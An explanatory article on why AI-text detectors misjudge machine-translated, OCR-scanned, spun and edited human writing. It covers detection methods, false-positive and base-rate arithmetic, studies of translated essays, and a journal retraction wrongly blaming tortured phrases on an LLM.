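# Telling AI-written text apart from translated, scanned, spun and other human-made text

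## How text gets mistaken for AI output, and how the mistakes are counted

AI-text detection means judging from a finished text whether a large language model (LLM) wrote it. An LLM is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Teachers, journal editors and website moderators make this judgment by eye or with a detector, software that scores how likely a text is to be LLM output. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the web pages open to automatic collection contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost nothing before 2022.

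The other pages, and nearly all older writing, were produced in other ways, and some of that writing is stiff, repetitive or garbled. A text's production pipeline is the sequence of steps that produced it. For example, a conference paper might begin as a draft in Farsi, go through Google Translate and end with a copy editor. Different pipelines can produce similar wording, so a reader who notices something odd about a text may be noticing the effects of translation software, scanning or editing.

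### Pipelines and the marks they leave

People's writing varies most when they write freely, in their own language and without tools. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) compared texts in two benchmark collections and found that the human texts differed more from one another than the LLM texts did. LLM texts are more alike because the model tends to choose words that are probable in their context.

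Machine translation reduces the variety of a text's vocabulary. *Machine Translationese* (2021) attributes this to systems that do not reliably distinguish synonyms or variant forms of a word, so common choices can crowd out rarer ones. Human translations also differ in style and structure from text first written in the same language, and linguists call these differences translationese. Machine and human translations share some of these features. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained without any machine-translated text still labelled machine-translated English as translated 90% of the time. It also detected some translationese in English that LLMs had written from scratch, but a version trained on other data detected almost none, so that result may be specific to one dataset.

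Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns scanned pages into editable text, and it makes mistakes that typists rarely make. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) lists "ri" read as "n", "m" read as "iii", and errors from columns that the software separated wrongly. In a collection of scanned Polish texts from before 1918, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) puts the share of corrupted words at 1.57%. Newer OCR services run on AI and can add content that was not on the page. For the blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the organiser of a romance-book community scanned 45 old books that had no digital edition, converted them with such a service and ran the result through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram flagged four of 8,029 segments, and the flags fell on tables that the OCR service had invented, in one case on a blank page.

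A text spinner swaps words for synonyms, usually to hide copying from plagiarism checks. This produces tortured phrases, which are nonsensical substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Verbatim copying adds no telltale signs, so the copy has only those already in its source.

Professional editing and second-language writing both tend to make prose more regular. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that a careful writer may remove the eccentric word choices that make human prose hard to predict, and that someone writing in a second language may rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. Expert editing makes LLM text harder to detect, according to the survey of earlier experiments in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). But *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that machine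 translation corrected by a person can still resemble raw machine translation more than an unaided human translation does.

### How detectors score a text

The oldest family of detectors relies on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. At each point in a sentence the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", to borrow an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, "blue" or "clear" gets a fair share and "refrigerator" almost none. Perplexity averages these probabilities over the words that the text really contains. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the formula for a whole test collection; for a single text of M words it becomes

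$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log_2 p(w_i)}$$

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word, given the words before it.

If a model gives the four words of "She opened the door" probabilities of 1/16, 1/32, 1/2 and 1/4, their base-2 logarithms are −4, −5, −1 and −2. These average −3, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8, meaning that each word is on average as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely words. If a text spinner then replaces "door" with "portal", which has a probability of 1/1024, the logarithms average −5 and the perplexity quadruples to 32.

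LLM prose consists largely of probable words, so perplexity detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes how one popular detector, GPTZero, works. It runs each sentence through an open model such as GPT-2 and records the sentence's perplexity. It then measures how much perplexity varies between sentences, called burstiness, on the assumption that human writing varies more. A small classifier combines the two measures into a verdict.

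Perplexity methods treat predictable prose as a sign of AI, but people write predictable prose too. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native writers. Well-known texts are misjudged for another reason. The American Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that LLMs predict it almost word for word, and *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives it as an example of human writing that perplexity methods misjudge. Text copied from any much-reprinted source has the same problem.

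Perplexity also depends on both the wording of a text and its subject. If an LLM is asked for a limerick about a Norwegian tax form, its answer will contain words that look improbable to any model that hasn't been given the request. A second family of methods corrects for this by comparing the predictions of two models. Binoculars, a widely used example, uses two related LLMs, an "observer" and a "performer". It first computes the text's perplexity under the observer. Then it measures how improbable the performer's predictions for each next word are according to the observer, a figure called cross-perplexity. The score is the perplexity divided by the cross-perplexity. A low score means that the words of the text are about as predictable as an LLM's own guesses would have been in the same places, and the detector flags the text.

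Methods like this are called "zero-shot" because nobody trains them on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, note that these methods need at most a cut-off score. Another zero-shot method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a text and checks whether its probability falls, as it typically does for generated text.

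The third family consists of classifiers trained on labelled examples. Emi and Spero started theirs with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, when LLM text was still rare enough to ignore. For each document in a sample of these, they had an LLM write a "mirror", a text on the same subject in the same genre. For an essay, they asked the LLM for a title that would suit it, then for a new essay with that title. They trained a neural network to separate originals from mirrors and ran it on the rest of the human-written documents. They then generated mirrors for the documents it wrongly labelled as AI and trained it again on the enlarged set.

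A classifier of this kind can learn patterns that no formula describes, but its accuracy depends heavily on its training data. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of training, their classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the Enron archive, a large public collection of company mail. After they added Enron emails to the training set, it made no mistakes on 1,000 others from the archive.

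### Two labels for many histories

A classifier is trained on texts labelled human, such as reviews, news stories and student essays, and texts labelled AI, which are answers to fairly direct prompts. When someone submits a machine-translated essay, the classifier still gives it a score that falls on one side of the cut-off or the other. Perplexity and two-model methods also place every text on a single scale from human to AI. *Human Texts Are Outliers* argues that treating human writing as one distribution makes detectors generalise poorly to human styles absent from their training data. Geng and Poibeau (2025) observe in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that detectors usually target the output of the most common, direct prompts, which is a fraction of what LLMs can produce.

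One remedy is to add labels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*. Their detector sorts English articles into eight classes: human-written, AI-generated, AI-paraphrased, AI text that a model has rewritten to sound human, and translations from Chinese, Russian, Spanish and French. It scored 98.3 out of 100 for mean average precision, which measures how well it ranked articles from each class above the others, on articles from the LLM that had supplied its training data. On articles from four other LLMs, it scored between 41.9 and 76.9. It did better than rival detectors on average, but the experiment used only translations made by an LLM and had no class for scanned, spun or second-language text.

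Researchers also disagree about whether some texts count as human or machine-written. One definition that Geng and Poibeau quote counts as machine-generated any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes any page put through Google Translate. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of AI-written peer reviews, tells its LLM judges to label a review "human" if a person supplied the core content, even if software later translated or polished it. Visokay and colleagues count text that a language model has revised as AI text. If a detector flags a machine-translated review whose core content came from a person, the flag is correct under the definition Geng and Poibeau quote but a false alarm under the *CoCoNUTS* one. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher says which texts it counts as human and which as machine-written.

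### Error rates and thresholds

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of LLM-written texts that it labels as AI-written; the ones it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other texts that it labels as AI-written. The detector labels a text as AI-written when its score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

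To calibrate a detector, the tester scores texts known to be human and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share scores above it. Setting a low false positive rate (FPR) takes many texts. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of AI detection in mathematical papers, used pools of about 350,000 human passages to set an FPR of 0.1%, which leaves about 350 above the threshold. A school with a hundred old essays could not tell an FPR of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

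Changing a detector's threshold changes how accurate it appears, even though its scores stay the same. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4, with its own labels, caught 32.4% of proofs written by leading LLMs. When they reset its threshold to give a 0.1% FPR on mathematical passages, it caught 65.6%. Looser criteria also produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The FPR was very low when only the label "AI" counted as a flag, and about ten times as high when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted.

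For this reason Tufts and colleagues want researchers to report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. The more common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random LLM text above a random human one. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. One detector in their tests had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught fewer than 20% of LLM texts at an FPR of 1%.

A detector's FPR or TPR on one kind of text may not hold on another. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an open-source Pangram model to give a 1% FPR on human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, where practically every flag is a mistake, the model flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors were concentrated in particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. On a sample of 20,100 of these pages, the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two and the open model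 flagged 1,593. At a threshold meant to give a 1% FPR, Binoculars caught about 73% of the AI text in a benchmark of mostly 2023-era LLM output. Huang and colleagues used a stricter threshold and passages in the style of mathematical papers, and found that Binoculars caught under 1% of what leading models wrote.

### From error rates to wrong accusations

How likely a flag is to be right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts examined.

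If a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by LLMs, using a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it flags 90 of the LLM essays and 9 of the 900 human-written essays. Of the 99 flags, 9 are wrong, or one in eleven. If the FPR were 20% instead, the detector would flag the same 90 LLM essays and 180 human-written ones, so 180 of its 270 flags, or two in three, would be wrong.

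A flag is also less reliable when AI text is rare. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A flag is right 95% of the time if half of all essays come from an LLM, but only about 16% of the time if one in a hundred does.

People routinely interpret a flag without considering how common LLM text is. *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports the maker's false positive rate of one in 10,000 and takes it to mean that a flagged passage has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human. The rate is actually the chance that a human passage gets flagged. At that rate, if one text in every thousand were LLM-written and the detector caught nearly all of them, about one flag in eleven would still be false.

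Using two detectors helps if their mistakes are unrelated. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Requiring both detectors to flag a page therefore cut the false positives to about 0.3% of pages. It also lowers the TPR, since both must also flag an LLM text for it to be caught.

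### Several pipelines in one pile

A single FPR is an average over everything in the pile that an LLM did not write. If the pile holds several kinds of text, each with its own flag rate, the average conceals who bears the mistakes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reasoning backwards from evidence to its source, handles this directly:

$$P(\text{LLM}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s_{\text{LLM}}\, r_{\text{LLM}}}{\sum_k s_k\, r_k}$$

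Here s is a pipeline's share of the texts, r is the proportion of its texts that the detector flags, and the sum runs over every pipeline in the pile, including the LLM's.

Suppose the maker of the detector in the 1,000-essay example measured its 1% FPR only on free human writing, that 200 students wrote in their first language and then used machine translation, and that the detector flags 20% of such essays. All the figures are invented.

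| Pipeline | Essays | Flag rate | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM output | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Human writing, machine-translated | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Free human writing | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | | 137 |

Now 90 of the 137 flags are right, or 66%, while the maker's figure implied 91%. The true FPR for this pile is 47 out of 900, about 5%. That figure averages over two groups with very different rates, 20% for the students who translated and 1% for their classmates. If an instructor knows that a student always translates, the relevant comparison is with other translated essays. If LLMs wrote one in ten of the essays from such students, two thirds of the flags on them would be wrong, as in the earlier case with an FPR of 20%.

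The practical effect depends on the real flag rate. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the maker's own summary of one of its models, reports a rate of 0.17% on academic writing that had gone through Google Translate. With that figure in the table, the translated essays would add less than one flag, and about 7.5% of all flags would be wrong. But the test covered 600 texts, so the rate is based on a single mistake, and it included only one translation program and one genre. Each combination of steps, such as translating and then editing or scanning and then translating, has its own flag rate, and for most combinations no one has published a figure.

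### Resemblance and history

All of these calculations measure only what the wording of a finished text resembles. Geng and Poibeau note that human and LLM text are produced differently, but that in practice only the final text can be evaluated, and the two kinds of final text overlap considerably. Where they overlap, no detector can tell them apart from the words alone.

Schnell points out that a result such as "98% AI" could be a probability, a raw model score, or the fraction of sentences that look AI-like. Pangram 3.3, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1, and Masrour and colleagues explain that a value between 0.5 and 0.75 means "moderately AI-assisted". A score of 0.6 therefore describes the degree of AI assistance, not a 60% chance that an LLM wrote the text.

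Schnell separates four claims that people tend to confuse: that the text resembles LLM output, that an LLM is its likely source, that this person used an LLM, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence. An editor's prose might resemble LLM output with no LLM involved, and a student might have used an LLM in a way the course allows.

Schnell's own essay shows how little a single label, such as "AI-written", can convey about how a text was made. Schnell chose the problem. An LLM, GPT-5.6 Pro, connected it to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and drafted some portions. Schnell then checked the literature, corrected errors and rewrote most of the sections, and another model helped edit the language of some sections. Readers know this because the essay ends by explaining how it was written, but a detector would have to work from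 the final wording.

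## Human writing put through machine translation

When a person's writing is machine translated, the person supplies the ideas and drafts them in one language, and software then chooses almost every word the reader sees. A teacher who receives the English version may never learn that it was translated, and a detector scores only the English.

### The 2023 test of fourteen detectors

In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues measured how often detectors mistake human writing that has been machine-translated for AI output. They belong to a European working group on academic integrity and had noticed that earlier comparisons of detectors left out translation. The eight authors and a colleague each prepared one document for each of six classes. The last column gives the share of clearly correct verdicts, averaged over all the detectors.

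| Class | How the researchers produced the texts | Clearly correct |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | Wrote about 10,000 characters in English on a subject from their own field | 94% |
| Translated originals | Wrote about 10,000 characters in Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish, then used Google Translate (six texts) or DeepL (three) | 69% |
| ChatGPT, set one | Prompted the February 2023 version | 63% |
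| ChatGPT, set two | Did the same with other prompts | 70% |
| ChatGPT, edited | Swapped words and reordered sentences by hand | 30% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased | Ran the output through Quillbot, an AI rewording tool | 15% |

The correct verdict for the translated originals was "human". None of the human drafts had ever been online, even as an email attachment, so no LLM could have been trained on them.

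Between March and May 2023 the team ran all 54 documents through 14 detectors, for a total of 756 tests. Twelve of the detectors were free. Several accepted only short passages (2,000 characters for Compilatio, for example), so they scored only part of each long text. The two commercial systems, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, could process whole documents, and their makers knew about the test.

The detectors reported results in different forms, so Weber-Wulff and colleagues converted them all to a five-step scale. For a human text, a score of 80% human or more counted as correct, 60 to 80% as partly correct, 40 to 60% as unclear, 20 to 40% as a partial false positive, and anything lower as a full false positive. Four detectors gave only phrases such as "medium risk", which the researchers matched to the steps by hand. They counted both partial and full false positives as false accusations,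 assuming that a typical teacher would act on either but would not start proceedings over an unclear result.

Fourteen detectors and nine documents give 126 verdicts for each class. For the two human-written classes they came out as follows.

| Verdict | English originals | Translated originals |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 118 | 87 |
| Probably human | 4 | 19 |
| Unclear | 1 | 6 |
| Partly or wholly AI (false accusation) | 3 | 14 |

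The rate of false accusations rose from 2.4% to 11.1%. But most of the lost accuracy came from texts that detectors rated as less clearly human without flagging them as AI-written.

GPTZero made nine of the 17 false accusations, three on originals and six on translations. The other 13 detectors together made eight, all on translations. Eight detectors, including Turnitin, made none, but one of them, Content at Scale, never flagged any document in the test, so its lack of false accusations is not evidence of accuracy. GPTZero wrongly flagged half of the 18 human-written documents, but those nine errors were among 42 flags in all. Weber-Wulff and colleagues mistakenly write that half of its positive classifications would be false accusations.

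There were only nine translated documents, and the 14 flags on them were not independent, since one stilted translation could have set off several detectors. The translations were not versions of the English texts, so differences in subject and style may also have played a part. Still, all six detectors that flagged any human-written text flagged more translations than texts written in English.

### The same kind of text under the opposite label

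Weber-Wulff and colleagues treat a translated text as human writing, so they count it as an error when a detector flags one as AI-written. In CoAT, a 2024 Russian benchmark of 246,000 human and artificial texts, the artificial texts include sentences machine-translated into Russian from English, French and Spanish, so a detector that labels one of them human is marked wrong.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* reports detection accuracy on CoAT of 0.621 for machine translations, 0.768 for paraphrases and 0.99 for text that models generated freely. Half the texts in each comparison are human-written, so guessing would score about 0.5.

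Length explains part of this gap. CoAT's translations are 5 to 25 words long, while its freely generated texts are 85 to 400, and a longer text gives a detector more evidence. But detectors also recognised CoAT's paraphrases more often than its translations, though the two are equally short. A translation program has to stay close to its source, so it has little room for the repetition and invention that help detectors recognise freely generated text.

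The 0.621 accuracy does not determine the rate of false accusations. On an evenly split set, accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts the detector flags and the share of human texts it clears. A detector that flags 62% of translations and 38% of human sentences scores 0.62, and so does one that flags 34% of translations and 10% of human sentences.

The effect of the label is easiest to see by applying CoAT's rule to the nine translated texts from the 2023 test.

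| Detector | Translated texts flagged | If they count as human | If they count as machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 0 of 9 | No errors | 9 misses |
| Crossplag | 3 of 9 | 3 false accusations | 6 misses |
| GPTZero | 6 of 9 | 6 false accusations | 3 misses |

The verdicts are the same in the last two columns, but the ranking reverses. If the translated texts counted as AI-written, the 11.1% false positive rate (FPR) across all 14 detectors would become an 11.1% true positive rate (TPR), which is very poor.

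The right label depends on the purpose. A university that wants to know whether a student did the thinking has reason to count a machine-translated essay as human. Someone collecting web text to train a translation system wants to remove machine translations, even if a person wrote the original.

### Current commercial detectors

The products that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested have since changed, and most figures on how current products classify translated human writing come from the companies that sell them. For example, Masrour and colleagues at Pangram report that Pangram 3.3 falsely flagged one of 600 academic texts put through Google Translate.

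Originality.ai, another seller of detection software, published much higher figures of its own in *Does AI Translation Impact AI Detection?*. Its staff took 498 English texts by people and 498 by GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish and Portuguese and then back into English. They scanned every version with the company's detectors. The vendor reports these rates for the human texts:

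| Version of the human texts | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| English original | 0.40% |
| Translated into Portuguese | 0.40% |
| Translated into Spanish | 2.21% |
| Into Portuguese and back into English | 27.84% |
| Into Spanish and back into English | 28.02% |

The company points out that few businesses translate a page and then translate it back, and it calls the results for direct translation encouraging. But neither half of the experiment matches the case of a student who writes a draft in Spanish and submits an English translation. The direct translations ended in Spanish or Portuguese, and a different detection model scored them. The round trips ended in English, but the text translated in the last step was already a machine translation. Translating a real Spanish draft once might produce a rate lower than 28%, but the experiment doesn't measure how much lower.

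The vendor also reports that its detectors flagged every GPT-4o text in every version. If that holds, a flag on round-trip text is still weak evidence that an LLM wrote the original, because the detectors flag such text more often than round-trip text that a human wrote. If LLMs wrote one essay in ten and every essay were translated into another language and back, only 28% of the flags would be correct, compared with about 96% for the untranslated originals.

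Independent researchers have come close to testing how detectors treat human writing translated by an LLM, but have not done so directly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. The paper says the risk compounds for English learners who use AI to translate, but its percentages measure only editing. A detector that flags lightly edited English would probably also flag English worded entirely by an LLM, but that is an inference.

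There is even less evidence for other languages. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* found no study that gives false positive rates for both formal and translated Russian prose, and *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* evaluated detectors on Kazakh only in 2026.

### Giving translation a class of its own

One way to avoid the labelling dispute is to give translations their own class. Wang and colleagues do this because translation is often harmless and moderators may wish to ignore it, yet off-the-shelf methods such as Binoculars often report it as machine-generated. Their eight-class detector has four classes for translations, divided by source language because that language can be a clue to where a document first appeared.

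*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 78 languages. Its benchmark for detecting false news and AI-written news sorts texts into four classes: human-written, LLM-generated, machine-translated, and mixed human and AI. Detectors were scored by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed texts and wrong labels in each class, then averages over the classes. Guessing would score about 25%. When detectors were trained on some languages and tested on others, the best score was 80.6% for 20 languages with plentiful digital text and 62.1% for 58 with little. Training on all the languages together raised the best score for those 58 to 82.0%. The detectors mostly confused the mixed class with the LLM-generated one.

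The translated class in *BLUFF* does not seem to contain plain human writing, which limits what these promising numbers show about separating translation from generation. The class has 156,886 texts, exactly twice the 78,443 samples that LLMs produced for the benchmark. For each sample, an LLM edited or falsified a real news article, translated the result and wrote it up as both an article and a social-media post. The total suggests that the class consists of these two translated versions, which leaves no room for the human-written fact-checks that Lucas and colleagues also had a model translate. So *BLUFF* can show whether detectors recognise translations of text that an LLM had already reworked, but not how they treat translations of text that a person wrote alone.

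Other research tries to detect only whether a person or a program translated a text, regardless of who wrote the original. *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model* (García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez, 2026) presents a detector meant to keep machine translations out of the web text used to train translation systems, since too many of them make the systems worse. The detector needs both the source sentence and its translation. It runs the pair through NLLB, an open multilingual translation model, as if NLLB were producing the given translation word by word, and records the internal state of one of the model's middle layers at each word. A small classifier, trained on sentences with known human and machine translations, then uses these states to estimate whether a person or a machine translated the sentence.

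Accuracy on the development data averaged about 73% across all language pairs and translation systems, compared with 50% for guessing. For pairs without English, such as German and Spanish, the method beat earlier ones by at least five percentage points. One of those earlier methods, LLMixtic, had come first among 125 entries in a 2024 contest for detecting machine-generated text, so success at detecting LLM prose does not fully carry over to detecting machine translation.

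García-Romero and colleagues also found that machine translations have lower perplexity than human translations of the same sentences. This is a likely reason for the extra flags in the 2023 test, because older detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. The comparison is inexact because they measured perplexity with a translation model that had access to the source sentence, while a detector scoring an essay has only the English text.

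Their method would be hard to use in a classroom because teachers seldom have the source text, and they tested it on single news sentences, not essays. A positive result also indicates only that a program translated the text, not whether a person or an LLM wrote the original.

### When the translator is an LLM

The translation programs in CoAT only translate. In each program, an encoder turns the source sentence into a set of numbers, and a decoder produces a sentence in the target language from those numbers. The user chooses only the languages.

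An LLM that translates is the same kind of program as one that writes essays, and often the same model. It predicts each English word from the source text, the user's instruction and the English it has produced so far, so its usual preferences in vocabulary and sentence shape can enter the translation. Trained detectors have learned these patterns from LLM output. A detector may therefore be finding actual LLM patterns in an LLM's translation, whereas with an older translation program it reacts to a resemblance between two kinds of machine prose.

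A user can also ask an LLM to do more than translate a draft, such as make it more formal, shorten it or improve the argument, and each added request moves the result further from the draft. The effect on a detector's score is hard to predict. When Geng and Poibeau gave LLMs the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with several different prompts, the scores of the results varied widely, and in many cases the processed version looked less machine-generated than the original. Turing's paragraph is an unusual test case, since its fame may make it highly predictable to a language model.

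Nobody has cleanly measured how much it matters to detectors whether the translator is an older program or an LLM. Weber-Wulff and colleagues used DeepL and Google Translate, Originality.ai used only Google Translate, and Wang and colleagues used LLMs. García-Romero and colleagues included both kinds of translator, including an LLM called Tower, but they compared machine translation with human translation, not with LLM-written essays. An experiment could settle much of this by translating the same human drafts with an older program and with an LLM, then scoring both versions with a current detector.

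Whether a flag is correct can also depend on the type of translator. If "AI-written" means that an LLM chose the words, a flag is correct on an essay translated by an LLM but wrong on the same essay translated by an older program. If it means that an LLM came up with the essay's ideas, both flags are wrong. A teacher who sees "AI-generated" on a report will probably assume the second meaning.

### A label for human ideas in a model's English

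Several recent detectors assume that a text has two parts, which may have different authors. *Triospect* (2026) calls these content (C), meaning what the text says and in what order, and expression (E), meaning how it is worded. With H for a human source and M for a machine, a text by a person alone is (C_H, E_H) and a text by an LLM alone is (C_M, E_M). A disguised LLM text keeps its content C_M but gets new expression from a person or another program. *Triospect* defines detection as telling both kinds of LLM text from purely human text.

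A person's essay in an LLM's English is (C_H, E_M), which belongs to neither side of that definition. Written out in full, the possible histories look like this:

| History | Content | English wording |
|---|---|---|
| Person drafts in Latvian, another person translates | Person | Person |
| Person drafts in Latvian, older program translates | Person | Translation program |
| Person drafts in Latvian, LLM translates | Person | LLM |
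| LLM drafts in Latvian, older program translates | LLM | Translation program |
| LLM writes in English | LLM | LLM |

A detector with a single scale gives each of the five rows one number, so to fill in both columns it would have to measure content and wording separately. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) tries two ways of doing this. One extracts a short outline of a text's main ideas and a list of its typical phrases. The other restates the ideas in plain, neutral language and separately keeps the style and tone without the ideas. The second preserves more detail and worked better for detection.

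*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) distinguishes a text's creator from its editor. Its detector looks for signs of the creator in how the parts of an argument relate to each other, and for signs of the editor in the small units of discourse within those parts. This approach ought to suit translation, because a translator normally keeps the order of an argument while replacing the wording. But the detector has no class for translated text. Its four classes are human text, LLM text, human text polished by an LLM and LLM text made to look human. The paper tests the detector on a single benchmark and acknowledges that a real text may have gone through a longer sequence of edits.

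Another response is to declare translation out of scope. In *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for journalists and fact-checkers that is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. They write that detection should be kept apart from legitimate automatic content such as machine translation and grammar correction, and that their classifier therefore looks only for machine text with a malicious purpose. This policy is sensible, but a classifier cannot determine purpose from wording. Theirs places each sentence in one of four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", so the sentences of a harmless translation are labelled in the same way.

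The fairest label for such a text states its history, such as "written by the author in Latvian, translated into English by an LLM". Originality.ai similarly tells customers that AI translation is not AI authorship. This label credits the person with the argument and discloses where the prose came from. Whoever set the rules can then decide whether the translation is allowed. A biology teacher may not care who chose the English words, but an English composition teacher is grading those words and may reasonably refuse the essay, even though the LLM contributed none of its ideas.

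The main objection is that content and wording cannot be fully separated. *Triospect* claims only that they are partially separable. Almost any competent translation of a lab report would preserve its findings. In a personal essay or a poem, much of the content lies in the phrasing, so a reader of the English version is reading the translator's work as much as the author's. An LLM can also add a reason, an example or a qualification that was not in the draft, and then "written by the author" is no longer quite true. Someone who has the Latvian draft can check for such additions by comparing it with the English, which is not possible from the English text alone. The draft would still need its own evidence that a person wrote it.

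## Copied and spun papers blamed on language models

People usually use text spinners to hide that they copied a text. Spun text can be so strange that readers blame an LLM, as the academic publisher Sage did in an official notice in 2025.

### The notice that Sage had to correct

In February 2022 Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* published a paper on detecting plaques in coronary arteries. It used "cardiovascular breakdown" instead of "heart failure" and "attractive resonance" instead of "magnetic resonance". According to the paper, treating "weakness", possibly meaning anemia, would lower costs "while diminishing dreariness and mortality", where the usual word for "dreariness" is "morbidity".

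Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, reported the case in *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* (2026). In March 2025 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, flagged the paper on PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work. Sage retracted it in October 2025. According to the notice, tortured phrases may be a sign that someone used an LLM to get copied text past plagiarism software. Cabanac replied on PubPeer that this was inaccurate, because the phrases come from text spinners. In January 2026 Sage issued a correction conceding that the notice had been wrong to attribute the phrases to an LLM, but the paper stayed retracted.

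### How a spinner makes a tortured phrase

A basic spinner replaces some of a text's words with entries from a thesaurus. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) gives the example of "The cat is eating its food", which becomes "The feline is savoring its meal". Everyday prose stays fairly clear after this, but technical terms don't, because their meaning belongs to the whole expression rather than its separate words. "Big data" becomes "enormous information", and "randomized control trial" becomes "randomized controlled preliminary".

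Most of the phrases in the Sage paper seem to come from choosing the wrong sense of a word. The explanations below are inferences from the phrases themselves.

| Phrase in the paper | Standard term | Probable wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive resonance | Magnetic resonance | "Magnetic" as in a magnetic personality |
| Pixel astute investigation | Pixel-wise analysis | The suffix "-wise" read as the adjective "wise" |
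| Outward appearance acknowledgement | Face recognition | "Recognition" as in recognition for good work |
| Dreariness and mortality | Morbidity and mortality | "Morbidity" as gloominess |

At the same point in a paper about heart scans, an LLM would give "magnetic" a far higher probability than "attractive". Established terms are among the most predictable parts of a scientific text, so an LLM is least likely to vary its wording there.

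Spinners also reuse substitutions, so the same odd phrase can turn up in unrelated papers. Martel and colleagues cite earlier research finding that about 94% of the vocabulary in these tools does not change regularly. But one term may have several substitutes. The Transmitter's *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases* describes a paper that called the random forest, a standard machine-learning method, both "arbitrary timberland" and "irregular woodland". An author who had learned the wrong name would probably have used only one.

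That also counts against the charitable explanation that the writer's English was poor. In *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, an essay on research fraud, Besançon (2025) grants that non-native speakers sometimes write unfortunate sentences but points out that they tend to know the terms of their own field. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that authors who defend the phrases often call them regional or personal preferences. Some add that such replacements are a good way of "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature", which comes close to admitting that the tool was meant to hide copying.

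### Cabanac's test and the argument from dates

Cabanac gave two reasons for ruling out an LLM. He reproduced tortured phrases from the 2022 paper with Spinbot, an online spinner, but could not produce any with LLMs. The paper also came out nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The Spinbot result is strong evidence, because it shows that a tool available to anyone generates these phrases. Besançon's failure with LLMs is weaker evidence, because it depends on what he asked them to do. When he had an LLM replace every word of an abstract with a synonym, it turned "visualization concepts" into "depiction notions" and "wave of polluted research" into "surge of tainted scholarship". So an LLM can write like a spinner when told to. But someone who wants to disguise a copied paragraph has no reason to give that instruction, because an ordinary request for a paraphrase produces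 smoother prose that is harder to catch.

The dates rule out ChatGPT but not every LLM. Lay, Lentschat and Labbé (2022), in *Investigating the detection of Tortured Phrases in Scientific Literature*, note that language models could already produce paraphrases close to human writing in 2020. But models that fluent are unlikely to have produced "pixel astute investigation", so the dates and the wording together make a stronger case than either does alone.

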